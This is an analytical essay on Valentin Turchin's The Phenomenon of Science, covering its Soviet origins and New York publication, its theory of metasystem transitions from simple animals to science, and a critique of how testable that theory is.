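# Valentin Turchin's The Phenomenon of Science: its argument, origins and reception

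## Where did The Phenomenon of Science come from, and why was it first published in New York?

Valentin Turchin, a Soviet physicist and computer scientist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) in Russian, and Columbia University Press published it in English in New York. The book covers the evolution of life, thought, culture and science. Turchin claims that one kind of event accounts for the great advances in this history, from the first living cells to modern scientific theories. He calls it the metasystem transition, in which several systems of an earlier kind combine into a new system under a new level of control. Examples include the appearance of language and the development of the scientific method. Variations arise by chance, and those that suit their environment survive, without any goal directing the process.

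Turchin took his concepts from cybernetics, the study of control, communication and organization in living things, machines and societies. He needed a vocabulary general enough to describe the evolution of both species and theories, and he thought cybernetics supplied it because its terms fit chemical, biological and social phenomena equally well. He also said that the field's success in modelling purposeful behaviour and in pattern recognition had made the book possible.

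### Turchin's work and the origin of the idea

Turchin, born in 1931, trained as a theoretical physicist and began his career studying neutrons and solids at a physics institute in Obninsk, a Soviet science centre near Moscow. In the 1960s he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and turned to information theory and computing. There he created Refal, a programming language that became widely used in the Soviet Union. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* (1990), Cliff Joslyn, an American student of Turchin's, places Refal in the same class as LISP and Prolog. A Refal program consists of rules, each pairing a pattern of symbols with its replacement. The computer finds a rule whose pattern fits the current expression, makes the replacement and starts again. This suits tasks that involve manipulating symbols, such as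 those in algebraic formulas or the text of other programs.

Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science at Columbia University, wrote the foreword to the American edition. He describes Turchin as one of the Soviet Union's leading computer specialists, with more than 65 publications. He says Turchin believed this experience let him treat evolution more rigorously than earlier writers had.

Turchin writes in his preface that he first used the metasystem transition to analyse the sign systems of science, the languages and notations in which scientists record what they know. The move from arithmetic to algebra at school is a simple example of such a transition. Pupils go from working with particular numbers to working with general statements about numbers, so the operations of arithmetic become the objects of a new activity. Turchin then found that he could describe the whole evolution of life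 on earth in the same way, and this discovery led to the plan of the book.

The finished book therefore runs in the opposite order to Turchin's own thinking. He started with the languages of science, but the book opens with cells and ends with scientific theories and industrial production. His starting point explains why the title names only science, though Graham suspects that the title is also a deliberate echo of *The Phenomenon of Man*, by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Turchin asks his readers to look at humanity from outside, as if from space, and to see people as combinations of matter that produce words and write symbols. He then sets out to explain how such behaviour could have arisen.

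Turchin wrote for a broad public and assumed no more than a secondary education. He left out the individual natural sciences, apart from some ideas of modern physics, and chose not to analyse how science interacts with production and social life.

### The manuscript in the Soviet Union

Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist who later worked with Turchin, writes in Principia Cybernetica Web's *"The Phenomenon of Science", a book on MSTT* (Metasystem Transitions Theory) that Turchin developed the book in Russia during the 1960s. Joslyn's notes date the book to 1970. The two dates are compatible if Turchin worked on the text through the later 1960s and finished it in 1970.

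Graham, writing in June 1977, is the main source for what happened next. He reports that a leading Soviet publishing house accepted the manuscript, that its preliminary reviewers praised it, and that publication stopped only after Turchin had been criticized on other grounds. Heylighen also says the reviews were good, and he attributes the rejection to Turchin's political activities. But his page dates from 1997, and he may well have got the story from Turchin or from Graham's foreword, so it adds little independent support.

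Neither Graham nor Heylighen names the publishing house, says when it changed its mind, or explains how the Russian text left the country. Heylighen writes only that it "got to the West". Turchin had ways of getting his writing abroad, since a political statement of his appeared in the West in September 1973, but it is not known whether the book took the same route.

### Turchin's dissent

Graham dates Turchin's political difficulties from 1968, when Turchin and hundreds of other scientists and intellectuals signed letters against the crackdown on dissidents that came before and during the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. He also wrote an essay, *The Inertia of Fear*, which circulated in samizdat, the underground copying and sharing of manuscripts. In 1970 he joined the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the historian Roy Medvedev in an open letter calling for democratization.

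Turchin later expanded the essay into a book. *Samizdat Update, December 1975 (38.20)* (1975), published in the underground human rights bulletin *Chronicle of Current Events*, summarised the book's first part. In it, Turchin described his views as positivist and socialist, though not Marxist. He wanted gradual democratic change and thought critics of the system should look for a way out of its dead end without setting themselves up as a hostile force. In much of the text, he criticised historical materialism, the official Marxist theory of history, from the standpoint of a scientist and cyberneticist.

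Turchin suffered his heaviest professional penalties after he defended Sakharov. When the Soviet press attacked Sakharov in September 1973, Turchin was one of the few people in the country who spoke up for him. By then he headed a laboratory at another institute, which designed automated systems for the construction industry. According to Graham, the institute denounced him, demoted him to senior research associate, and dismissed him in July 1974. Over the following months he found that other employers had blacklisted him.

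Sakharov's appeal to the scientists of the world on Turchin's behalf, dated 9 July 1974, supports this account. The *Chronicle of Current Events* recorded it in *Letters and Statements, December 1974 (34.19)* (1974). Sakharov wrote that Turchin had lost every possibility of research or teaching because he had defended and explained Sakharov's views on international problems in the statement published in the West. If Graham has the month right, Turchin must have been dismissed in the first days of July.

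Joslyn instead writes that Turchin lost his laboratory after *The Inertia of Fear* appeared in samizdat, but before he wrote *The Phenomenon of Science*. Graham's chronology seems more reliable because he wrote within a few years of the events and gives months and job titles. Sakharov also gives the same cause as Graham in his appeal.

Turchin had meanwhile helped to found the Soviet group of Amnesty International and became its chairman. The police searched his apartment and interrogated him. His wife, a mathematician, supported the family. Several American universities invited him to teach in 1974 and 1975, but the Soviet government refused him an exit visa.

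All this made the book very hard to publish in the Soviet Union, regardless of its content. Soviet publishing houses answered to the state, so if one dropped an author for political reasons, the author could not simply take the manuscript to another.

### Did the content play a part in the ban?

Graham insists that the book first appeared abroad because of what Turchin did after writing it, not because of its content. He writes that Turchin finished the book before "these personal difficulties" began, but he traces the political difficulties back to 1968, and Joslyn dates the book to 1970. Graham most likely meant the demotion, the dismissal and the police searches, which all came in 1973 or later. If so, Turchin was already known for signing protest letters when he finished the manuscript, and a Soviet publisher still accepted it.

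The content carried some political risk, though. Turchin compares human society with a multicellular organism, and he warns that in a vulgarized form the comparison "can easily lead to the conception of a fascist-type totalitarian state". In the last sections of the book he suggests how people might work for greater social integration without creating such a state. A Soviet editor could have taken the warning as a remark about fascism, which would have been acceptable in Moscow. Someone who also knew *The Inertia of Fear* would have read it differently, because Turchin titled the first part of that book "Totalitarianism" and applied the word to the Soviet Union.

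The two works are also close in theory. In a review of both books, *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin* (1986), Joslyn describes the later version of *The Inertia of Fear* as extending the evolutionary scheme of *The Phenomenon of Science* to society. Official philosophers in the Soviet Union also had reason to dislike the preface to *The Phenomenon of Science*. In it, Turchin says that cybernetics is attacking the traditional philosophical theory of knowledge, and he expects it to take over a large part of the subject, much as physics and astronomy once displaced natural philosophy.

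Even so, the warning about totalitarianism is unlikely to have caused the ban. If it was in the manuscript that the Soviet reviewers read, they praised the text and the publisher accepted it with the warning included. If Turchin added it later for the American edition, it cannot have influenced a decision already made in Moscow. Officials may still have gone back to the manuscript once Turchin was in disgrace and objected to things they had earlier let pass, though Graham, Heylighen and Joslyn don't mention this. But Graham was writing while Turchin was still in Moscow, when some Western writers expected Turchin's arrest, and calling the book "essentially nonpolitical" was also a way of protecting him. Graham is probably right about what stopped the book, but he perhaps makes its content sound a little too innocent.

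If the book dates from 1970, Turchin was still working on it at the end of the 1960s, but none of the three writers reports any later revision. In the undated preface, he complains of philosophers who accuse cyberneticists of ignoring the "fundamental difference" between the forms of the movement of matter, and he retorts that the same philosophers profess the unity of the world. Both phrases are standard in Soviet Marxist philosophy. Turchin would have had little reason to pick that quarrel if he were addressing American readers for the first time, so the preface, at least, seems to come from the manuscript meant for Soviet readers. Only a comparison with the original Russian typescript could show whether he sharpened the last chapter's remarks on totalitarianism after he lost his post.

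### New York, and the later editions

The Columbia edition of *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) has 348 pages and the subtitle *a cybernetic approach to human evolution*. Brand Frentz translated it with some help from Turchin, who knew English well and gave his opinion on how to translate one of the book's central terms. So the two men were in touch while Turchin was out of work in Moscow and unable to travel.

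That changed within months of Graham's foreword. The *Chronicle of Current Events* gives the details in *Those Who Have Left, November 1977 (47.8-3)* (1977). On 4 October 1977 investigators summoned Turchin for questioning in the case of Alexander Ginzburg, who had worked as Sakharov's secretary before his arrest. They put to him the theory that the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn had placed Ginzburg close to Sakharov to widen his own influence. Turchin refused to answer. The investigators then sent him to the visa office, where officials who had earlier refused to let him leave gave him an exit visa valid until 15 October. He left on 14 October.

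His son, the historical scientist Peter Turchin, recalled the departure forty years later in *1977–2017* (2017). In his view, Leonid Brezhnev's government had decided to get rid of the last dissidents, although they had no influence on events, by driving some abroad and imprisoning others. Joslyn likewise writes that Valentin Turchin would almost certainly have been imprisoned if he had stayed. The family travelled through Vienna to the United States, so the book and its author reached New York at about the same time. In 1979 Turchin joined the computer science faculty of the City University of New York.

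*The Inertia of Fear* also came out in New York, first in Russian. Khronika Press, an émigré publisher, issued it in 1977, and Columbia University Press published Guy Daniels's translation in 1981, according to the publication details in Josephson's review of *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview* (1983). *The Phenomenon of Science* took longer to appear in Russian, the language Turchin wrote it in. Joslyn reported in 1986 that nobody had published it in the Soviet Union. The Moscow publisher ETS published a Russian edition in 2000.

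## What is a metasystem transition, and how does it lead from simple animals to human thought?

*The Phenomenon of Science* begins with Darwin's theory of natural selection, which Turchin takes as given in the first chapter, *The Initial Stages of Evolution*. He calls its combination of chance variation and survival the method of trial and error. He adds that the varied copies living things make of themselves may become parts of a larger organism, and that selection then also acts on how the parts fit together.

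Trial and error soon becomes too slow. Turchin shows this with a small nervous system that has 100 receptors, the cells that register the state of the surroundings, and 100 effectors, the cells that set off muscles or glands. Each cell is either active or at rest, so n receptors can register 2^n different situations. Each effector can respond to each situation in two ways, which gives 2^(2^n) possible rules for one effector and 2^(n × 2^n) for all n of them. For n = 100, the number of possible nervous systems has roughly 10^32 digits, and most of them would be useless to an animal. Even if every atom in the visible universe tested a billion of these systems per second for billions of billions of years, less than a billionth of the total would be tested.

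In the second chapter, *Hierarchical Structures*, Turchin explains how complex nervous systems could arise. An animal with two light receptors, one on each side of its body, can move toward or away from light if a nerve cell registers the difference between their signals. Because so few parts can combine in only a few ways, the useful combination can arise by chance. Growth and reproduction then copy the whole combination, and each copy serves as a single part in the next round of trials, so a hierarchy forms.

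This reasoning explains why complex organisms are built in levels, and it is the most convincing in the early chapters. It depends on each new level being useful to the animal when it appears, a condition Turchin states openly. He supports this condition less well, by pointing out that animals with complex nervous systems exist and that primitive animals can recognize only primitive things. Both facts fit his account, but neither shows that the levels appeared one at a time, each of them useful.

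### The definition

Turchin, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the third chapter, builds his main definition on this pattern. At every stage of evolution, he writes, an organism has a "highest controlling device", the part that arose most recently and has the highest level of organization. A metasystem transition then involves three changes:

1. The organism comes to have many copies of this device.
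2. The copies join into a single whole.
3. Through trial and error a new subsystem forms that controls the copies, and it becomes the highest controlling device of the next stage.

The new controller and the copies together make up a metasystem. Turchin uses "control" to mean that the controller receives information from the parts below it, processes it and sends back orders that change their state. The parts also specialize. Muscle and nerve cells, for example, have lost abilities that a cell needs to live alone.

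Turchin gives a second version of the definition that leaves out anatomy. In this version, the highest activity of the old system becomes controlled, and the new activity is controlling it. He can therefore write each transition as a formula, "control of X = Y", even when nobody knows which structures are involved. He needed this version because, he writes, "we know virtually nothing" about how the brains of higher animals are organized.

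The structural and behavioural versions of the definition do not always apply to the same event. Turchin says that the joining of cells into multicellular organisms is a transition in structure only and has no formula of its own, while his formulas for learning and thinking rest almost entirely on behaviour. Because an event can qualify on either ground, transitions are easier to find than the three-part definition suggests.

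In the fourth chapter, Turchin argues that an organism gains from a metasystem transition because something the environment had fixed becomes variable, and therefore open to trial and error. An animal with only inborn reflexes reacts to a given situation in the same way all its life. An animal that can change its reflexes can try new connections between situations and actions and keep the ones that work, so selection that once took many generations can happen within a single lifetime.

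### The sequence from movement to culture

Turchin begins with a stage in which the chemical foundations of life form, followed by six transitions. The formulas for the first four transitions come from chapter 3, and those for the last two come from chapter 4.

| Formula | What comes under control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| control of position = movement | where the parts of a cell lie | cilia and flagella put parts of a cell in motion |
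| control of movement = irritability | when the animal moves | a hydra squeezes into a ball when a needle pricks it |
| control of irritability = complex reflex | how stimuli lead to actions | a sea animal rises or sinks until it reaches water at 16°C |
| control of reflexes = associating | which situations lead to which actions | a dog salivates at a whistle that has accompanied food |
| control of associating = thinking | which representations go together | a person without a hammer drives in a nail with a bronze bust |
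| control of thinking = culture | how people think | a child learns the language of its community |

Turchin uses an imaginary sea animal to explain what he means by a representation. One of its nerve cells, A, fires at a frequency that depends on the temperature of the water. Another cell, Z, always fires at the frequency that A would have at 16 degrees, the temperature that suits the animal best. An effector registers the difference between the two frequencies and changes the volume of the animal's shell, so that the animal rises to warmer layers if the water is too cold and sinks if it is too warm.

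Z could have arisen as a copy of A that had no connection to the receptor. Its state corresponds to a situation that may not exist now, and Turchin calls such a state a representation. A goal is a representation that the animal compares with its present situation in order to act. Other copies can store past situations as memories. Turchin claims only that copying and selection could produce an animal that works like this, not that any real animal does.

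Turchin's evidence from real nervous systems includes a study of the frog's eye by Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They placed an electrode on the frog's optic nerve and moved dark shapes around in front of it. They found four types of cell, which responded respectively to lasting contrast, small convex edges, moving edges and sudden darkening. So the frog's eye sorts the image before any signal reaches the brain. This supports Turchin's claim that animals recognize things through a hierarchy of simpler features, but it doesn't show how that hierarchy evolved.

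The frog also shows the limits of inborn connections. It leaps at any small moving object, including a piece of rubbish on a thread, but it can starve among insects that keep still. An animal that associates can do better, because its own experience creates new connections. When a whistle regularly comes with food, both lead to the same internal state, which causes salivation. Later the whistle alone is enough to cause it. Turchin argues that associations can also include time, so that a dog can foresee where a piece of sugar will fall and catch it. He defines knowledge as having such a model of reality in the brain, so by his definition the higher animals have it too.

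### Control of associating

Turchin argues that before thinking appeared, an animal could connect two things only if it had experienced them together, whereas a human being can connect any two things at will, such as an elder tree in the garden and an uncle in Kiev. Most of these connections are worthless, but a few are useful ones that the environment would never have supplied.

Turchin illustrates the difference with a dog, a bench and a fence. The dog knows that it can drag the bench. It also knows that it can jump over the fence from the bench, and does so if someone puts the bench in place. But without training it never moves the bench there itself. In Turchin's view, it lacks the imagination to picture the bench beside the fence as a goal.

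He then gives a more abstract version. Suppose that an animal is in situation A and wants to reach situation Z. It knows only which situations it can reach in a single step:

- from A: B, C or D
- from B: E or F
- from D: G, H, I or J
- from H: B or C
- from I: B, C or Z

The animal looks for Z among the situations it can reach from A in one step. Z isn't there, so the animal either does nothing or tries actions in no particular order. A person imagines having taken the first step and asks what would then be possible. Going from A to B leads only to E or F, which don't help. Going from A to D leads to I, which leads to Z, so the solution is A, D, I, Z. Starting from the goal is quicker in this case, because only I leads to Z, only D leads to I, and A leads to D. Either way, the person has added new chains to the list without any new experience.

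An animal acting by trial and error might also happen to go from A to D to I to Z, given enough time. In *A Dialogue on Metasystem Transition* (1995), a conversation between himself and an imaginary sceptic, Turchin explains that trying out actions in the imagination is much faster than trying them in the world, and that a person can reject a fatal plan without dying of it. This explains well why planning would help a species survive, whether or not one accepts the rest of the theory.

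Turchin calls his view of thinking a hypothesis and supports it by comparing its consequences with what people do. If people can form associations at will, they should be able to make tools for a particular purpose, give things arbitrary names, and adopt plans that go against instinct. They should also enjoy forming new associations for their own sake, and Turchin finds this enjoyment in children's play, humour and the sense of beauty. He argues that animals learn only through reward and punishment, whereas babies learn without either and become bored when there is nothing new.

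This one assumption connects a wide range of human traits, which counts in its favour, but Turchin already knew of all these traits when he made it. The claim about reward is a better test because experiments on animals can check it.

### Growth below the top level, and tools that make tools

Turchin says that a controller begins to form while the organism still has only a few copies, since trial and error can work only with small numbers. Once the controller exists, extra copies become useful and multiply, although the three parts of the definition might suggest that a large stock of copies comes first. He calls this pattern the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, because the growth takes place one level below the top.

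In humans, the top level is the control of associating, and the level below it is whatever forms the associations. If the law is right, this lower level should have expanded once the control appeared. Turchin points to the human cerebral cortex, which is much larger in area than a horse's or an orangutan's. He thinks the brain stores associations there, so a larger cortex would mean more memory.

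The stairway effect concerns repeated metasystem transitions. In the fifth chapter, *From Step to Step*, Turchin compares it to a small child at the bottom of a giant staircase. For years the child can't climb even one step, but once it is big enough to climb the first, it can climb all the others.

Turchin's main example is toolmaking. Someone makes a tool, B, to work on a material, A. They then make another tool, C, to produce better versions of B, and later a tool, D, to improve C. Each tool becomes something for the next tool to work on. The process can continue because the toolmaker is present at every step and can apply the same principle again. He sees modern industry as the result.

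### Does the concept explain development or only redescribe it?

Midway through chapter 5, Turchin writes that "we can assume" that any qualitative change comes from a metasystem transition somewhere in a system, and he calls this assumption highly probable. By the end of the chapter he states it as a law, writing that "development always takes place by successive metasystem transitions". Between the two statements he surveys the history of technology, so his case for the law depends heavily on how well those examples fit.

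Farming fits best, because farmers and herders gained control over wild plants and animals, a food source that people could not control before. There are many similar units, and they multiply once the control exists, as one would expect from the law of branching growth. But under the definition in chapter 3, the units must be copies of the earlier system's highest controlling device, and sheep and barley had never controlled how hunters and gatherers found their food.

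Metalworking fits the definition less closely, because nobody joined copies of an earlier controlling device under a new one. Turchin includes it because people began to make the material for their tools instead of using stone or wood as they found it. This let them vary the properties of the material, which the environment had fixed before. The date is also flexible. Turchin says that pottery and leather tanning really started this transition, and that metal marks the point when its advantages became obvious.

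Turchin argues in the book that engines form a new level, which controls the moving parts of machines. But human and animal muscles already moved those parts, so engines replaced muscles in an existing role. In the 1995 dialogue, he describes the same industrial revolution as people gaining control over natural sources of energy, so the thing controlled is energy rather than the machine's moving parts. If the concept of a metasystem transition can fit one event in two such different ways, it doesn't rule out very much. Automation is a better example, because it adds a level that controls the engines themselves.

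The weakest case is the spear with a stone point. Turchin counts it as a transition because its maker creates a system out of subsystems, but any assembled object would meet that standard. The point and the shaft differ, and neither the spear nor its making contains a new controller over copies of anything.

So these examples fit only a looser idea, in which people gain control over something they previously had to accept, or combine existing things into a new whole. Turchin later relaxed the definition. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, he and Joslyn allow a transition in which a controller forms over a single system, without any copying. That definition can include metalworking, but it loses the link to the argument about copying small successes, which was the best reason for expecting transitions.

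The law is also hard to falsify, because Turchin allows the transition to take place at any level of a system, even in a minor part. If a critic found a great advance with no new controller, Turchin could reply that the transition had happened at a lower level, and no one could examine every part at every level to check. A transition that led to no further advance would not count against the law either. Turchin accepts that an ant colony is a metasystem made up of ants, but calls it a blind alley.

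In the dialogue, Turchin says that something new emerges when a neutron decays into other particles, but that this is not a metasystem transition. If so, the assumption in chapter 5 about "any qualitative change" is false as he worded it. He could reply that a decaying neutron isn't developing, because development means an increase in organization. But unless he could recognize such an increase without looking for new levels of control, the law would be true by definition. By the dialogue's own standard, a statement has meaning only if some path leads from it to predictions, and a vague path makes its meaning vague. The law in chapter 5 has at best a very vague path to predictions.

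Turchin defends his distinction between animals and people in a similar way. When the sceptic in the dialogue starts to object that his own dog was cleverer than Turchin's, Turchin interrupts to say that he means a "schematic dog". To him, a chimpanzee that makes a stick to get at a banana is a border case. He says that if anyone showed him a chimpanzee that could make a stone axe, he would call it a primitive man. By that standard, no animal could refute the claim that only human beings fully control their associations, because any animal that did so would count as human.

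The law of branching growth is easier to test because it concerns the order of events. If toolmaking is a sign that our ancestors could control their associations, most of the brain's growth should have come after the first tools. Turchin gives figures that allow a rough check. Pithecanthropus, an early human now classed as *Homo erectus*, made hand axes and had a brain of 800 to 900 cubic centimetres, compared with 600 to 685 for a gorilla and 1,200 to 1,700 for a modern human. These figures agree with the law, although Turchin says only that tools and brains developed in parallel. Fossils of an ancestor with a brain of modern size, from long before any sign of toolmaking, would count against him, unless that ancestor had made wooden tools that rotted away.

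## How does the book explain science, and what does it conclude about society and ethics?

According to Turchin, the human brain largely finished evolving about 40,000 years ago, and development since then has been cultural. He then follows that development through language, logic, mathematics and physics. In the last chapter he asks what people should do with the power that science gives them.

### Language as an extension of the brain

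Turchin is more interested in how people use language to build models than in how they use it to communicate. He imagines a scout who watches enemies go in and out of a cave. The scout bends a finger whenever a man enters and straightens one whenever a man leaves. When the group moves off, the scout can see from his bent fingers how many men have stayed behind in ambush. He could keep track of two or three men in his head, but not many more without some kind of counting.

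Writing extends this much further. Most people can multiply small numbers in their heads, but they need pencil and paper for anything harder, and no single mind could hold all the calculations and observations behind a modern theory. Turchin therefore describes the brain and language as two systems that do the same job, one using nerve cells and the other using words and symbols. He calls society a super-being, with people and the things they have made as its body and language as its nervous system. From chapter 5 onwards he usually calls the super-being "culture".

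Turchin agrees with the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf that language guides thought, but he doesn't think it determines what people perceive. Sapir and Whorf argued that each language leads its speakers to divide up the world in its own way. Turchin says Whorf underestimated how much the brain sorts impressions before words are involved. He points out that ancient Greek had one word for both dark blue and green, yet the Greeks could surely see the difference.

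Turchin thinks people first used language to control language itself when they began to say "yes" and "no". The word "cat" refers to an animal, but "yes", in reply to "This is a cat", refers to the relation between that sentence and the animal. Animals have signals for accepting or refusing something, but he says none of these signals are about other signals. Logic continues this development, because its rules govern how one sentence may follow from another.

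### Critical thinking

People could judge single sentences long before they made a habit of questioning their own ideas. Turchin thinks this habit, which he calls critical thinking, arose with the first civilizations, no more than 6,000 years ago. People began to ask why they thought something, whether they could think otherwise, and what would follow if they did. He counts this as a metasystem transition because people began using language to control how they use language. They could then examine and change their words, explanations and customs.

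Before this, Turchin argues, people treated a name as a real part of whatever it named. He takes most of his examples from Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, a French ethnographer who collected reports about peoples outside Europe. The people of Dahomey, for instance, kept their king's real name secret because they believed an enemy could use it to injure him. In another report from West Africa, a young man took up a fetish that was supposed to make him invulnerable and let someone shoot him in the arm, and the shot broke the bone. The sorcerer explained that the man had offended the fetish by sleeping with his wife on a forbidden day, and everyone, including the wounded man, accepted this.

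Turchin takes the story to show people who can't test their beliefs. But the sorcerer saved a principle with a patch, and Turchin describes physicists doing something similar. When an experiment contradicts a theory, he writes, they first look for a fault somewhere between its general principles and the prediction, and they may add patch after patch before they give up the principles. Physicists do sooner or later compare the patched theory with a rival, whereas nobody in the story proposed one. Scattered reports by outsiders are weak evidence that whole peoples never made such comparisons.

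Turchin gives social causes for the transition. Higher productivity, contact between tribes and the division of society into classes led people to compare their ideas with other people's. Critical thinking then raised productivity further. He thinks the transition was complete in Greece about 2,500 years ago, when philosophy, logic and mathematical proof appeared.

### From arithmetic to algebra

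The Babylonians calculated the area of a circle as 3r², while the Egyptians used (8/9 × 2r)², or about 3.16r². Neither people left anything like a proof, so a Greek who learned both formulas had to find some other way to choose between them. Turchin suggests that such disagreements helped lead the Greeks to start proving things. They began to require that every formula follow from a few obvious truths. Formulas became the objects of a new activity, and their number grew enormously over the next two centuries. Turchin sees this as an example of his law of branching growth.

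The step from arithmetic to algebra shows more clearly what controls what. Turchin explains it with the methods of al-Khwarizmi, a scholar of the early ninth century who wrote in Arabic. Suppose someone has to solve this equation:

7x − 11 = 5x − 3

The method called *al-jabr*, from which algebra gets its name, moves each subtracted number to the other side, where it becomes an addition:

7x + 3 = 5x + 11

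*Al-muqabala* means subtracting the same amount from both sides of an equation. Subtracting 3 and then 5x leaves 2x = 8, so x = 4.

Turchin says that someone who only wants to know x is still doing arithmetic, even with a general method for finding it. Algebra begins when people study the equations themselves and work out rules for changing one into another. The study and transformation of equations then controls the solving of numerical problems, and problems that had seemed unrelated turn out to have the same solution.

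Growth followed here too, as mathematicians took up new classes of equations. In 1545 the Italian Girolamo Cardano published general solutions for equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. Mathematicians also began to use negative numbers and their square roots, which they called "false" or "imaginary." They half apologized for these numbers, but used them because they led to correct ordinary answers that nobody could reach otherwise.

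A new notation completed the change. In the late sixteenth century the French mathematician François Viète used letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones, so he could write equations in general form. But he still thought of the letters as lengths, areas and volumes, and he would add only quantities of the same kind. To write what we now write as A³ + BA = D, he had to specify that B was an area and D a volume. René Descartes dropped this requirement in 1637. His letters stood for relations between quantities, such as the ratio of a line to a chosen unit, so he could add any of them. Turchin regards this as the start of a language that could describe any measurable phenomenon.

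The move from arithmetic to algebra is the best worked example in the book. Turchin identifies both the controlling and the controlled activity, and can point to a burst of growth below the new level. The example fits only the behavioural version of his definition, because the same people did both the arithmetic and the algebra and no separate structure took control.

The history is harder to reconcile with the stairway effect, Turchin's claim that one transition can open the way to a whole series. The Greeks had already made the transition to proof, yet geometry advanced little between Apollonius, around 200 BC, and Descartes. Turchin blames Plato, who taught that mathematical objects exist in a separate world of perfect forms. Mathematicians who believed this had little reason to invent symbols for something they couldn't picture, such as a relation. The explanation is plausible, but if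 a culture's philosophy can stop it after one transition, the stairway effect can't predict when a series will continue.

### Science and metascience

Turchin argues that the scientific method brought observation and theory-making under control in the seventeenth century. Scientists controlled observation through experiments, using a theory to decide what conditions to set up and what to look for. They also began to build theories deliberately, in mathematical language.

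On this view a theory is a model, like the scout's bent fingers. Turchin concludes that a theory's general principles are more or less useful, and that it makes no sense to call them true or false. He judges a theory by how much it predicts, how simple it is, and above all whether it helps science expand into new areas. He takes this last criterion from the philosopher Philipp Frank, who gave the example of Copernicus's system, in which the planets circle the sun. Newton's laws of motion grew out of that system, and Frank could hardly imagine Newton finding them if he had started from Ptolemy's older one.

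Turchin's main evidence comes from quantum mechanics. When physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two holes, the flashes on a screen behind it build up a pattern of peaks and gaps. This pattern is not the sum of the patterns from each hole alone, as it would be if each electron were a tiny ball that went through one hole or the other. The equations of quantum mechanics predict the result very well without any picture of a moving ball, and Turchin infers that theories don't need such pictures. He also calls it meaningless to ask how the electron "really" moves, but that is an interpretation the experiment doesn't settle.

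When Turchin wrote the book, physicists had no satisfactory theory of elementary particles, and he thought everyday experience could no longer supply the concepts they needed. He therefore proposed metascience, a mathematical theory whose objects would be scientific theories. Given a set of facts, metascience would show how to construct a theory that describes them and makes correct predictions. It would control how theories are made, much as algebra controls how numerical problems are solved.

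Turchin admits that he can hardly picture even the outlines of metascience. He also quotes Albert Einstein, who said that no one can teach a method for finding the general principles of a theory. Metascience would have to provide something close to such a method. The precedent of algebra doesn't help him much, because people worked out its rules after solving equations for centuries, whereas physicists have only a few fundamental theories to generalize from.

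### Science as the highest level

In the last chapter, Turchin calls science the highest level in the organization of matter. Matter gave rise to life, life to human beings, human beings to culture, and culture to critical thinking and then to science. Nobody has found anything above science, and its models have greatly increased human power over nature. He concedes that his ranking covers only the known universe.

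Turchin also uses "highest" to mean both newest and controlling. Science may be the newest level, but by his own definition a controlling level must also control the levels below it. He spends much of the chapter arguing that science should direct society, which implies that it doesn't yet.

Turchin supports his view of science as the growing tip of evolution with figures, mostly from the 1960s. The number of scientific articles was doubling every 12 to 15 years. The number of scientists was doubling every 15 years in Western Europe, every 10 in the United States and every 7 in the Soviet Union. Population, production and science were growing at rates in the ratio 1:2:4. Turchin considers these proportions healthy and compares them to those of an evolving animal, whose muscles grow faster than its body and whose brain grows faster than its muscles.

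The ratio is very rough. Turchin puts population growth at about 2 per cent a year, so the ratio would imply that science grows at 8 per cent, doubling every nine years. The number of American scientists was growing at nearly that rate, and the number of Soviet scientists faster. But a doubling of articles every 12 to 15 years amounts to only 5 or 6 per cent a year.

Turchin also thought that this growth would soon lead to a crisis, because scientists had to choose between reading articles and working. American estimates suggested that 10 to 20 per cent of research, at a cost of $1.25 billion, was unnecessary because someone had already done similar work. The share of applications for inventions in coal-cutting machinery that Soviet examiners rejected as repetitious rose from 40 per cent in 1946 to 85 per cent in 1961. Turchin wrote that without principles for choosing between projects, prestige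 and personal contacts often decided. He therefore wanted scientists to study and control how they organized research. Since science had become closely tied to industry and politics, he concluded that society as a whole needed scientific control.

These figures make a good case for better catalogues and a fair one for studying how science works, but they do little to support scientific control of society. If an engineer repeats an existing design for a coal cutter, that suggests the engineer couldn't find the earlier one, but it doesn't show that science should be what Turchin calls society's "supreme judge and master".

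### The forecast about machines

Turchin hoped that machines would take over the routine parts of science, starting with storing and selecting information, and would later devise experiments under the guidance of metascience. He considered an activity creative only until someone found the rules for it, so people would keep moving on to more creative work. But he thought machines couldn't handle scientific information well enough until scientists had completely formalized the language of science.

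As of 2026, language models can search, summarize and compare scientific articles that nobody has formalized, so Turchin was wrong about this condition. He was closer to right about proofs, since a computer can check every step of a proof only after a person or a program has written it in a formal language.

### The ethics of evolution

Turchin accepts that if science is to direct society, someone must still choose the final goal. People can use science to predict what will happen if they do something, or to work out what they must do to reach a goal, but not to decide what the final goal should be. He borrows a comparison from an American philosopher, who said that studying train timetables is no use to people who don't know where they are going.

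Animals don't have to decide what to desire because instinct fixes their goals, and in early societies custom does much the same for people. Critical thinking removes this certainty, because once people realize that upbringing and reflection shape their desires, they start to ask what they should desire. Turchin rejects the answer that human nature already contains a longing for knowledge, beauty, justice and love. He points to reports of children who grew up among animals and showed no sign of these values. People inherit only the ability to control their associations, he says, which allows many goals without requiring any of them.

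Turchin bases his ethics on evolution, which he says tends towards more complex organization. In his view, teachings that oppose this tendency perish because they contribute nothing lasting. He also believes that everyone protests against death. Religions offered an immortal soul, but Turchin thinks that people raised on modern science can't believe in one. He argues that they can live on only through their effect on the world, which must be constructive if it is to last. The will to immortality therefore leads a person to choose a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe, which Turchin calls the highest good. He returned to this idea in the Cybernetic Manifesto, a short statement he later wrote with Joslyn.

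Turchin argues that even one person among billions can contribute something, because individual actions cancel out only when people act independently of one another. In a connected society, a small act can have large consequences, as in the rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to the defeat of an army.

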